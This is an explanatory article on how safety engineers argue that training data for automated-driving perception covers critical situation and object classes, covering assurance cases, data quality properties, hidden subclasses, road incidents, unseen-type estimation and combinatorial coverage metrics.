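# Arguing that training data covers all classes of critical situations and objects in automated driving

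## What must be argued about the training data, and why?

Automated driving systems use machine learning largely for perception, which means working out from cameras and other sensors what surrounds the vehicle. A perception function learns to find pedestrians or read traffic signs from examples, not from rules written by an engineer. Anyone who wants to put such a function on the road therefore has to explain why the examples were sufficient. That explanation is part of the assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

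### From labelled examples to a detector

Training a pedestrian detector starts with images from a vehicle's camera. People draw a bounding box, which is a rectangle, around every pedestrian and label it with an object class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The developers feed the images to a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, and the network outputs its own boxes and class names. A loss function expresses the difference between these outputs and the human labels as a single number. The training algorithm adjusts the values slightly to lower that number, and repeats this step many times over the whole dataset.

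A network can fit its training images closely and still fail on new ones, so a low training loss is not enough. On the road, the network must generalise, which means performing correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing safety evidence, therefore calls for a separate verification dataset that an independent team can use to test the finished model.

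*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the rule that the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives requirements for the detector from it. At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing, it may miss an object in no more than one video frame in five, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. These requirements would apply equally to conventional software, but a programmer could not write a detector from them because they don't specify which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. The labelled images specify this through examples.

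Training data stands in for a written specification because, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". This lets developers skip a description that nobody knows how to write, but it makes the safety engineer's job harder. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for building safety cases for learned components. It points out that leaving requirements implicit becomes a serious problem for rare events, which include accidents. A reviewer may notice that a written specification has no clause about wheelchairs, but would find it much harder to notice that a hundred thousand street images contain no wheelchair.

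### Where the hazard comes from

A dataset can only be sufficient for a particular use. Developers define that use through the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed the system for, such as road types, places, weather and light. In their crossing example, Gauerhof and colleagues choose British roads in daylight, with variable weather. Excluding night or snow reduces what the data must contain, but the developers then need a way to stop the car from driving itself in those conditions.

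Inside the ODD, a detector can miss a pedestrian even when the camera is intact and the code has no bugs, because the learned function is not good enough at that kind of image. Safety engineers call such a limitation of the intended function a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. For example, if a detector is poor at picking out figures with little contrast against their background, the weakness may go unnoticed on a clear day. Fog is a triggering condition for this detector because it reduces contrast.

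Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians in a simulator and published the complete safety case for its learned component. They follow the process of ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, in which engineers analyse and test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet those that remain. Thin training data can cause a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is then often something the data lacked. The concern remains despite better networks. Feifel's doctoral dissertation, defended in December 2025, still starts from the observation that changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose insufficiencies in a pedestrian detector.

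### The assurance case of 2017

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) outlines a possible assurance case for a learned detector. Its example is a convolutional neural network, a type well suited to images, which detects objects for a collision avoidance system. The paper presents the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams, and almost any assurance case has the same parts as its diagram.

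The top-level claim is the statement that the argument has to establish. In the paper, this claim is labelled G1 and states that the residual risk associated with functional insufficiencies in the object detection function is acceptable. A context element defines the terms of the claim. Here it is the set of requirements on the detector, such as locating persons from a given distance, with a given lateral accuracy and given rates of missed and false detections. A strategy explains how smaller claims together support the top-level claim, and evidence, such as test reports and analyses of the dataset, supports the smallest claims at the bottom.

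The argument also rests on assumptions, which it uses without proving:

- A1 concerns the operational profile of the environment, such as which types of object occur in it and how often.
- A2 concerns the inputs, for example that the camera has enough resolution to show a person at 100 metres.
- A3 concerns the method: with the right settings and the right training data, a network of the chosen kind is capable of meeting the requirements.

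Burton and colleagues go through the causes of functional insufficiency in machine learning and claim, for each cause, that the developers have dealt with it. This yields five sub-claims.

- G2: the developers have defined the environmental context well, and the training data reflects it.
- G3: the function is robust against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Pedestrians and vehicles change in appearance over the years, and human drivers may change their habits around automated cars.
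- G4: the function behaves uniformly over critical classes of situations. The threat here is the adversarial example, an image that looks the same as another to a human eye but gets a completely different answer from the network, with high confidence.
- G5: the function tolerates differences between the platform on which it was trained and the one in the car, such as a different image filter.
- G6: the function tolerates changes in the system around it, such as a new lens or a different mounting height for the camera.

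The argument needs five claims, of which G2 is the one about the training data itself. A flawless dataset would establish G2 but do little to support G4.

In 2017, Burton and colleagues offered three criteria for supporting G2. The first is volume, meaning enough data for a statistically relevant spread of scenarios and for the network's internal weightings to stabilise. The second is coverage of known critical scenarios. Engineers use experience and physical knowledge to identify classes of scenario that the function should handle alike, such as day and night driving, weather conditions and traffic situations. Some classes are rare, so developers will have to seek out examples or produce synthetic ones. The third is the minimisation of unknown critical scenarios, since nobody will know some of the critical combinations during design. The chapter recommends addressing these through a systematic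 search for classes within the training data, combined with statistical coverage during training and validation.

The three criteria differ greatly in strength. Volume is easy to count but proves little, because a million images could all show sunny motorways. Only the known scenarios come with a list that an assessor could check against the dataset. For unknown scenarios there is no natural stopping point, and the chapter gives no threshold for any of the three criteria. Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time, so developers must keep monitoring performance in the field.

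The structure also assumes a function with a narrow task. Burton and colleagues contrast object detection with end-to-end learning, in which a single model covers everything from sensor inputs to braking and steering. Engineers can define and measure a detector's miss rate. For an end-to-end model, the safety requirement is something like "avoid collisions with other vehicles", which is much harder to turn into a measurable criterion. It is also less clear which classes the data must cover, because the examples have to specify how to drive well in addition to what to detect.

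### The claim of 2019, word by word

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) list distributional shift among the causes of poor performance in learned functions. They note that critical or ambiguous situations may be rare, or so dangerous that the training data represents them badly. Developers must therefore argue either that the training dataset holds "an appropriate distribution of all classes of critical situations and object classes" or that the chosen training produces "an appropriate level of generalisation".

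"Appropriate distribution" requires the data to include every class in the right proportions, but it does not specify those proportions. They might match the road, which would make critical situations very scarce in the data, or they might be equal for every class or weighted by the harm an error could do. For any of these standards, developers need some idea of how often situations and objects occur in the ODD, which the 2017 structure covered in assumption A1. If A1 were wrong, they would match the dataset to the wrong distribution.

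The claim that training data covers all classes is stronger than the 2017 aim of minimising unknown critical scenarios, which implied that some would remain. Read literally, the claim requires the developers to know that their list of classes is complete, and they cannot learn this by inspecting the dataset. Counting images can show at most that the data covers every class on the list.

The claim refers to classes because no dataset can contain every situation, so developers group situations and let a number of examples stand for the whole group. A critical situation class here is a group of driving situations in which a wrong output could lead to harm and which the function is expected to handle alike. The argument depends heavily on that expectation. If an engineer treats people pushing prams as one class, but the network responds quite differently to prams with and without a rain cover,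 then examples of uncovered prams are weak evidence of how it handles covered ones. The expectation that the network handles a class alike is G4 again, and because it concerns the trained network, the dataset alone cannot establish it.

The claim covers both situations and objects, and training data that covers an object class can easily miss critical situations involving it. For example, a dataset may contain a vast number of pedestrians but none stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk.

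Taken at face value, the "or" lets developers whose data has gaps rely on generalisation instead of coverage. But the two seem hard to separate fully. No future image will be identical to a training image, so even a function trained on perfectly covered classes has to generalise from the examples of a class to its other members. The second alternative adds generalisation to places where examples are few or missing. In the 2017 chapter, the authors already linked the two when they warned under G2 that a lack of diversity in the data erodes generalisation. The University of York, in *Sufficiency of training data*, asks for both sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment and a model that has not over-fitted to its training data. That seems the safer reading. Burton and colleagues add that, whichever alternative developers choose, the system should continue to perform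 safely as its environment drifts away from the training environment.

The 2019 pattern has six assurance claim points, where the main argument needs a further argument to justify confidence in it. Point 4 is that the training data are sufficient to produce a model that meets its performance requirements, and the coverage alternative fits most naturally here in a full assurance case. Point 5 is that the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim. Generalisation depends heavily on point 5, because developers can only demonstrate it on examples kept out of training. It also depends on point 3, which covers the training process and the choice of model. All of these points depend on point 1, the validity of assumptions about the ODD.

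Burton and colleagues devote most of their paper to test evidence, with a set of formulas and an experiment on half-hidden pedestrians, but only one sentence to point 4. They also warn that a test dataset is likely to share the biases of the training data. If both came from the same drives through the same cities, a good test score may only mean that the same things are missing from both.

### Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate

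Safety engineers need checkable properties to define what makes training data sufficient. Ashmore and colleagues proposed four, which Gauerhof and colleagues use to write data requirements, as do Hawkins and colleagues.

Data is relevant to the extent that it matches the desired behaviour in the intended operational domain. For example, a collection of German road signs is not relevant to a car intended for British roads. For the crossing detector, Gauerhof and colleagues require images, taken from a vehicle's perspective, of the types of pedestrian that may use crossings on British roads. An aerial photograph of a crossing may therefore be irrelevant even if it shows dozens of pedestrians.

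Completeness concerns how the samples are spread across the domain, including whether suitable combinations of features are present. The detector's data should show pedestrians of different ages, sizes, gaits and poses, alone and in groups, partly hidden and in full view, at distances up to the 50 metres at which the car must decide. Combinations matter because a network can learn accidental pairings. If every child in the data stands beside an adult, the network may learn to look for the adult as part of detecting the child. Ashmore and colleagues extend completeness to failures elsewhere in the system. They place a cracked lens in this failure domain, but treat a fly on the lens as part of the operational domain. They list measuring completeness with respect to the operational domain as an open challenge.

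Balance concerns whether some classes or features within a dataset are under-represented compared with others. The simplest measure is the number of samples in each class, but equal counts can hide other imbalances. For example, a dataset with as many pedestrians as cyclists is balanced by class, but it is badly unbalanced by age if nearly all of its pedestrians are between 20 and 40 years old. Hawkins and colleagues warn about this kind of hidden bias. According to Ashmore and colleagues, such an imbalance is straightforward to detect, but its effect on the model is difficult to understand.

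Accuracy is about measurement and labelling. Gauerhof and colleagues require each bounding box to contain the entire pedestrian and to be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. If the label cuts off an outstretched arm, a model may appear to locate the pedestrian to within 50 centimetres when it does not. The correct class can also be unclear. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two careful labellers could well disagree.

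Completeness and balance are the properties most directly related to the coverage claim. But an irrelevant or mislabelled image should not count towards coverage, and testing on such images provides little evidence about generalisation.

### What each route has to prove

The coverage route needs four premises:

1. The class list is sound. It omits no critical situation class or object class in the ODD, and each class groups cases that the function really does handle alike.
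2. The dataset holds enough relevant, accurately labelled examples of every class on the list.
3. The examples stand in the right proportions to one another.
4. There is a link from data to learned behaviour: training on this dataset produces a function that performs acceptably in every class.

The generalisation route needs one main premise, that the trained function meets its performance requirements where training data is thin or absent. It has three parts:

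1. The developers know where in the ODD the training data is thin or absent.
2. The function meets its requirements on independent test examples from those places.
3. Those test examples are a fair guide to the cases that nobody tested.

Counting images can support the second and third premises of the coverage route, but not the fourth, which requires evidence from the trained function. The generalisation route also depends on a complete list, because developers need a description of everything the vehicle might meet to know where the data is sparse. Any situation missing from that description will also be missing from their tests.

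## How is the list of classes drawn up, and what does it leave out?

Developers compile the list of classes from several sources. Hazard analysis identifies the errors that could hurt someone, the ODD description supplies conditions such as rain and low sun, and existing annotation schemes supply object names. Accident records add combinations that have hurt people before.

### From hazards to classes

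Engineers start a hazard analysis by asking what the car could do that would harm someone, such as failing to brake for a person or turning across the path of an oncoming vehicle. They consider the camera and the network only afterwards, when they work out which perception errors could cause this behavior. *The missing link* (2021), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, sets out a formal method for this second step.

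Their method begins with driving situations in which a wrong action by the car would lead to a crash, given how other road users react. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left at an intersection, and an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop. The engineers then describe the sequences of perception errors that would lead the car to turn anyway, such as the detector missing the oncoming vehicle or placing it too far away. Each description covers a series of images, for example "the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of frames". Salay and colleagues call the situation together with its error sequences a hazardous misperception pattern.

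*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, separates the triggering condition that makes a function fail from the traffic situation that makes the failure dangerous. Sudden glare may hide the car in front for one frame, but tracking software will very likely compensate for the missed detection. Even a longer failure need not cause a crash if the car in front is far away. A class of critical situations therefore has to describe both the triggering condition and the traffic situation. "Glare" alone is too broad, and developers cannot work out which images they need from "a short distance to the car in front" alone.

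Many triggering conditions come from the ODD. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an ODD, groups its attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Engineers choose the attributes that could affect the detector and divide each into levels, for example no rain, light rain and heavy rain. The taxonomy makes them less likely to forget an attribute, but they still have to decide where one level ends and the next begins. If a detector works when visibility is 200 metres but fails at 60, a single level called "fog" groups easy cases with dangerous ones.

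Object classes often come from labels made for another purpose. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, existing public datasets sort road users into broad categories such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks. Few of them separate people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, although these people are more vulnerable than other road users. The *PMMA* dataset has nine categories for them. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of over 8,000 images of vulnerable road users and small vehicles such as scooters, distinguishes active riders from stationary vehicles. This matters because a scooter with a rider may enter the road within a second, unlike one leaning against a wall. Developers who reuse a broad scheme cannot count examples of the classes it lacks, because the annotators gave wheelchair users and joggers the same label.

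Accident records are a useful check on the list, since they contain combinations that an engineer may not think of. But they mostly record the mistakes of human drivers. People crash because they are tired or looking at a phone, and rarely because they mistake a face on an advertising poster for a pedestrian, as an automated system might.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

The worked example below uses the crossing detector of Gauerhof and colleagues. Their requirements specify the hazard, the permitted errors and the ODD. The other attributes and levels are one plausible choice.

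1. **Hazard:** the car drives onto the crossing while someone is crossing.
2. **Situation:** the car is approaching at speed, and a person is on the crossing or about to step onto it, too late to get clear. If the car is already standing still, a missed pedestrian is not yet in danger.
3. **Perception errors:** from 50 metres before the crossing, the detector misses the person in more than one frame in five, or places the person more than 50 centimetres from the true position. An error of a metre could move someone from the road to the pavement.
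4. **Conditions from the ODD:** British roads in daylight, with three levels of weather (dry, rain, fog) and two of sunlight (low sun facing the camera, or not).
5. **The person:** four types (adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle), three views (front, side, back) and three degrees of occlusion (fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden).

Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216 classes, one of which is a partly hidden child, seen from the side, in rain without low sun. Adding three distance bands would raise the number to 648. Engineers may merge or remove combinations that hardly ever occur, such as fog with low sun in the camera.

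The wording of the hazard excludes anyone who crosses the road ten metres away from the crossing, so the list leaves them out. Checking the 216 classes against the images will not reveal this, because every class concerns a person at a crossing. The list also has no class for someone who has fallen over. The template of Salay and colleagues requires a guarantee that the error patterns cover all hazardous misperceptions in a given situation. This is good practice, but it does not help with situations left out of the hazard analysis.

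### Do the members of a class behave alike?

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that a network will handle all members of a class equally well. People analyse a difficult scene in terms of lighting, objects and behaviour, whereas a network learns correlations between pixel values and labels. Its weaknesses therefore may not match the distinctions people draw. A class may contain a hidden subclass, a group of cases that the class list does not name and the network handles much worse than the rest. If the group is small, good average performance on the class can hide it completely.

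Children are a hidden subclass where the only label is "pedestrian". In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues added age labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children to four datasets of street images, then ran eight pedestrian detectors on them. They labelled only images with people at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion, which excluded the hardest cases. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of adults and 43.89 per cent of children. At night, the figures rose to 37.72 and 63.20 per cent.

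A developer who looked only at a detector's results for the class "pedestrian" could easily overlook a high miss rate for children. Cascade R-CNN, the detector with the lowest miss rate for adults, missed 5.12 per cent of adults and 26.57 per cent of children. Because children made up only 3 per cent of the labelled pedestrians, its overall miss rate works out at about 5.75 per cent. Even if it had missed every child, the overall rate would have stayed below 8 per cent.

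A difference between subgroups may also appear only in combination with another attribute, such as time of day. In the same study, the detectors' average miss rates for women and men differed by 0.09 percentage points by day, but at night the rate for women was 3.37 points higher. The average gap between skin tones was 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

These results don't establish that too little training data caused the gap for children. Li, Chen and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, so size may be part of the reason. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found that the 24 best-performing methods of the time all missed children more often than adults. Brandao considers two explanations: children are rarer in the images, partly because they are in school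 during working hours, and they are also smaller and move in more varied ways. The cause matters for the coverage argument because more images of children would help with rarity but might do little for a detector that struggles with small figures.

Age is an obvious attribute to add, but detection also varies with pose, which few engineers would think of. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and worked out each person's pose from annotated joints. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47 per cent of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with bent knees or legs apart, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. The detectors' weakness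 with side views is worrying because someone crossing in front of the car usually appears side-on. The direction of these differences stayed the same when the researchers looked only at larger figures, so size does not explain them.

Hidden subclasses need not be rare, either. People with straight arms were about three times as common in these test images as people with bent arms, but the detectors missed them more often. The study also suggests that the level "partly hidden" in the crossing example is too broad. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, while hiding an eye, an ear or the nose raised it by only 4.7. A person behind a low parked car and a person whose face is out of sight should therefore not share a class. Detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps between groups.

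Developers have to find a weak subgroup before they can split its class. Willers and colleagues recommend specifying the data in human terms and then searching the raw images for what the specification missed. They suggest searching with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a space from which developers can sample systematically. This might reveal a group of images that nobody had named, but a person would still have to decide whether it is dangerous.

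Any such split also depends on the network. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that two implementations can perform equally well overall but have completely different weaknesses. A class that one model handles uniformly may contain a subgroup that its successor handles poorly, even if the developers train both on the same data.

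### Why the list stays open

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Bosch, also explain why no list can contain everything. In their example, a description of an intersection may need only the traffic lights, lanes, road users and similar elements if it is used to plan the car's movements. A description for a camera must add light, weather, colour and texture, and at the level of pixels the number of combinations is practically infinite. Engineers can't list them all, so the ODD remains a coarse description. Abrecht and colleagues recommend using it to plan where and when to record, and relying on recordings of real traffic for the details that nobody specified. For example, a recording of a wet street contains reflections and umbrellas even if nobody listed them. Simulation captures fewer such details because a simulated street contains mostly what its builders put there.

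Abrecht and colleagues treat insufficient coverage of the ODD as a separate problem. Developers can only collect a finite sample, and some objects will appear in it too rarely for the detector to learn them well. A rare event can matter as much as a frequent one if its consequences are severe. The problem is worst when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together make up too much of driving to neglect. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that there will always be a gap between the data and the ODD, and that developers must argue that the unknown part contributes sufficiently little to the residual risk. This claim is more modest, and much easier to defend, than the claim that the data covers all classes of critical situations.

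Developers may be unable to support even the modest claim. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that, if hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, developers could not afford to find enough of the unknown ones to reach high confidence, even if the vehicle handled every known one well.

New classes also appear after the developers have finished the list. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, whose riders are absent from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally label them as pedestrians. That label may be good enough to make the car slow down, but a planner that predicts movement at walking pace will get the rider's position a second later wrong. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the term ontological uncertainty for the possibility that a model leaves out some phenomenon, and holds that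 developers can never completely disregard it in an open environment. More images of pedestrians reduce uncertainty about pedestrians but not about objects for which the model has no category.

### Class lists and road incidents

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. The investigators gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also found that the system's design left out a class of situation, pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

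Uber's software had an object class for pedestrians but no situation class for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This omission was a design decision, and more pictures of people on crosswalks would not have corrected it. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to avoid this mistake. They hold that an automated vehicle should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that the ODD should cover all the behaviour it must tolerate, which would surely include people crossing where they shouldn't. However, they know of no method for defining an ODD completely, so the line between a failure inside it and an event outside it may remain vague.

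Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a different kind of problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo recalled the software in December. Its defect report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved on before the bus switched off its lights or withdrew its arm.

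School buses with active signals were therefore almost certainly on Waymo's list. The software reacted to the bus but then did the wrong thing, which suggests a fault in planning or design rather than an unknown object. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 fits this explanation less well. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Software that can send this question has a category for the situation, but it seems not to have determined on its own whether the signals were active. Human error at least contributed, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

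The recall may not have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and it told CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If so, a few dozen violations would barely lower the average performance for the class, so a hidden subclass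 can cause problems in planning as well as in perception.

Another recall in 2026 was issued because, according to NHTSA, Waymo's software could allow a car to slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The slowing suggests that the system had detected the water. If so, this was another case of the car mishandling a listed class. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had the update by 20 April 2026. These changes remove some of the dangerous situations from the ODD but do not make the car better at handling them. Excluding situations is a legitimate way to shorten a class list, provided that the car reliably avoids them.

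A collision does not necessarily mean that a class is missing from the list. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement, quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour. If that is right, perception worked, and the open question is how fast a car should drive past a school at drop-off time.

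Of these cases, only Tempe clearly involved a missing class. But the investigations mainly concern what the vehicles did, and their findings don't include how many school buses or flooded roads were in the training data, so they don't show that class lists are now nearly complete.

### Estimating the unlisted remainder

Developers can estimate how often the car will meet something new, even if their list is incomplete. One method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. They sort a sample of events into types, count the types that occurred exactly once, and divide this count by the number of events. Suppose they have recorded 10,000 encounters with people at crossings, and 120 types occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is 120 / 10,000 = 1.2 per cent, so they should expect about 12 such encounters in the next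 1,000.

We can see why this works by removing one encounter from the sample at random. Its type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 120 types that occurred once. The chance of this is exactly 120 in 10,000. If the next encounter on the road comes from the same distribution as the sample, the chance that its type is new should be almost the same.

The result is a share of encounters. To estimate the number of missing types, statisticians can use Chao's lower bound, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions among the related methods from ecology. The bound is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number of types seen twice. If 120 types had occurred once and 60 had occurred twice, the bound would be 120² / (2 × 60) = 120, so the developers should expect at least 120 types to be missing from their sample.

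A safety argument needs an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare their method with a standard bound for samples of fixed size. The bound adds a margin of (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n) to the estimate, where n is the number of events and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 encounters and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is about 5.1 percentage points, so an estimate of 1.2 per cent has an upper limit of about 6.3 per cent. A million encounters would reduce the margin to about 0.5 points. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search algorithm to find more accurate estimators, with roughly 80 per cent of the mean squared error of Good–Turing.

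For driving, developers would first need a way to sort recordings into classes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a method in which a tree of features assigns each recorded segment of a drive to a scenario class, and the developers count how often each class occurs. The number of classes that occur exactly once would go into the Good–Turing formula. But a fixed tree can only assign classes it already contains, so the estimate would cover only listed classes that have not yet appeared. To learn about unlisted classes, reviewers must be able to add a new class when a segment fits none of the existing ones.

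Li, Hays and colleagues allow for this in their method, which they designed for AI systems such as coding agents. Testers can decide during testing whether a failure is new, as long as adding failures to the record never makes a familiar one count as new again. The method counts only failures, so for a pedestrian detector the result would be the probability that the next encounter produces a kind of failure nobody has seen. Unlike the bound for a fixed sample, their bound also remains valid if testers check it repeatedly and stop once it is low enough.

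A network can hardly learn a type from one example, even though a type that occurs once no longer counts as unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore extends the idea from types with no examples to types with fewer than a chosen number. A developer who thinks a detector needs 50 examples of a class could estimate how much of driving falls into classes with fewer than 50.

All these estimates depend on independent sampling, which is hard to achieve on the road. If developers count video frames as events, one pedestrian may fill a hundred consecutive frames, so her type will never appear as a singleton and the estimate will be too low. Repeated drives along the same streets have a similar effect. A dataset to which engineers have added rare scenes no longer reflects how often such scenes occur on the road. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to samples from a different distribution, but testers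 need to know how that distribution differs from the one encountered in use.

The estimate also depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a new type. If the only types are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. If annotators record the colour of every coat, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. Developers should therefore fix the rule before they count, and it should separate the cases that the network handles differently, though the results on pose suggest that developers may not know which cases those are.

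The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same as those sampled. Nobody could have predicted electric scooters from a sample collected before they appeared, and a sample from Phoenix provides little information about snow in Boston.

Finally, the estimate does not measure severity. The unseen 1.2 per cent might be people in carnival costumes, whom the detector finds easily, or it might include people lying in the road. Even a much smaller share could be unacceptable. If a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, and meets one person at a crossing per mile, an unseen share of 0.01 per cent would mean 200 unfamiliar encounters a week.

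## How is coverage of the listed classes measured?

Developers can compare their dataset with a list of classes even if the list is incomplete. Coverage is the share of the listed classes, or of their combinations, for which the dataset holds enough examples. A figure such as "98 per cent coverage" means little unless we know which classes or combinations the developers counted and how many examples they considered enough.

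### Counting classes, levels and cells

The simplest measure is the number of images of each object class, which shows whether any class has none. Developers learn more by counting the images at each level of each attribute. The crossing example has five attributes with 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 levels, so they would check 15 counts, and a dataset without fog would fail the check. But they would not notice if wheelchair users appeared only in dry weather, because the counts for "wheelchair user" and "fog" could both be high.

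The most demanding count uses every full combination, or 216 cells in this example. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls such a grid the simplest metric for inputs with few dimensions. Developers check whether each cell contains data. Where possible, they should also set a target range for the metric and justify it. If they have good reason to think they cannot show adequate coverage with numbers, the catalogue allows a qualitative argument instead.

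Grids soon become too large to fill as conditions are added. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of traffic scenarios with 20 conditions of three levels each. The full grid has 3²⁰ cells, or almost 3.5 billion.

### Pairs and larger combinations

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between counting the levels of each input separately and requiring every combination of all inputs. It comes from software testing, where experience suggests that most failures depend on only a few inputs at once. Testers therefore try every combination of values for any two or three inputs, but don't deliberately cover larger combinations. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, gives driving examples of the same pattern. In one, two conditions were enough for a failure: a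 camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. In another, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of three conditions, which were rain, the direction of the sun and the angle of the car.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the measure as follows. Let Uᵗ be the set of all valid combinations of levels from t attributes, and let Dᵗ be the set of those combinations that appear in the dataset D. Then the t-way coverage is

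CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of combinations in a set. With t = 1, this is the share of levels that appear in the data. With t equal to the number of attributes, it is the share of filled cells in the full grid.

In the crossing example, weather and type of person form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of levels, and all ten pairs of attributes together form 89. If the dataset lacks wheelchair users in rain and in fog but contains every other pair, its pair coverage is 87/89, or 97.8 per cent. The two missing pairs are more useful than the percentage because developers can see from them exactly which images to collect.

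Pairs are much easier to cover than full combinations because a single image shows ten of them. Twelve carefully chosen images could show all 89 pairs, giving 100 per cent pair coverage but leaving 204 of the 216 full combinations empty. Such a dataset might contain children in fog and children who are mostly hidden, but no mostly hidden child in fog.

Coverage usually falls as t rises. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists measurements for real software test suites, including one for spacecraft control that covers 94.0 per cent of pairs, 83.1 per cent of triples and 53.6 per cent of five-way combinations. Coverage also depends on which combinations engineers count as "valid" in the definition. If they declare fog with low sun impossible, the pair is removed from Uᵗ, and the coverage of a dataset without it rises. Every such exclusion therefore needs a reason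 that an assessor can check.

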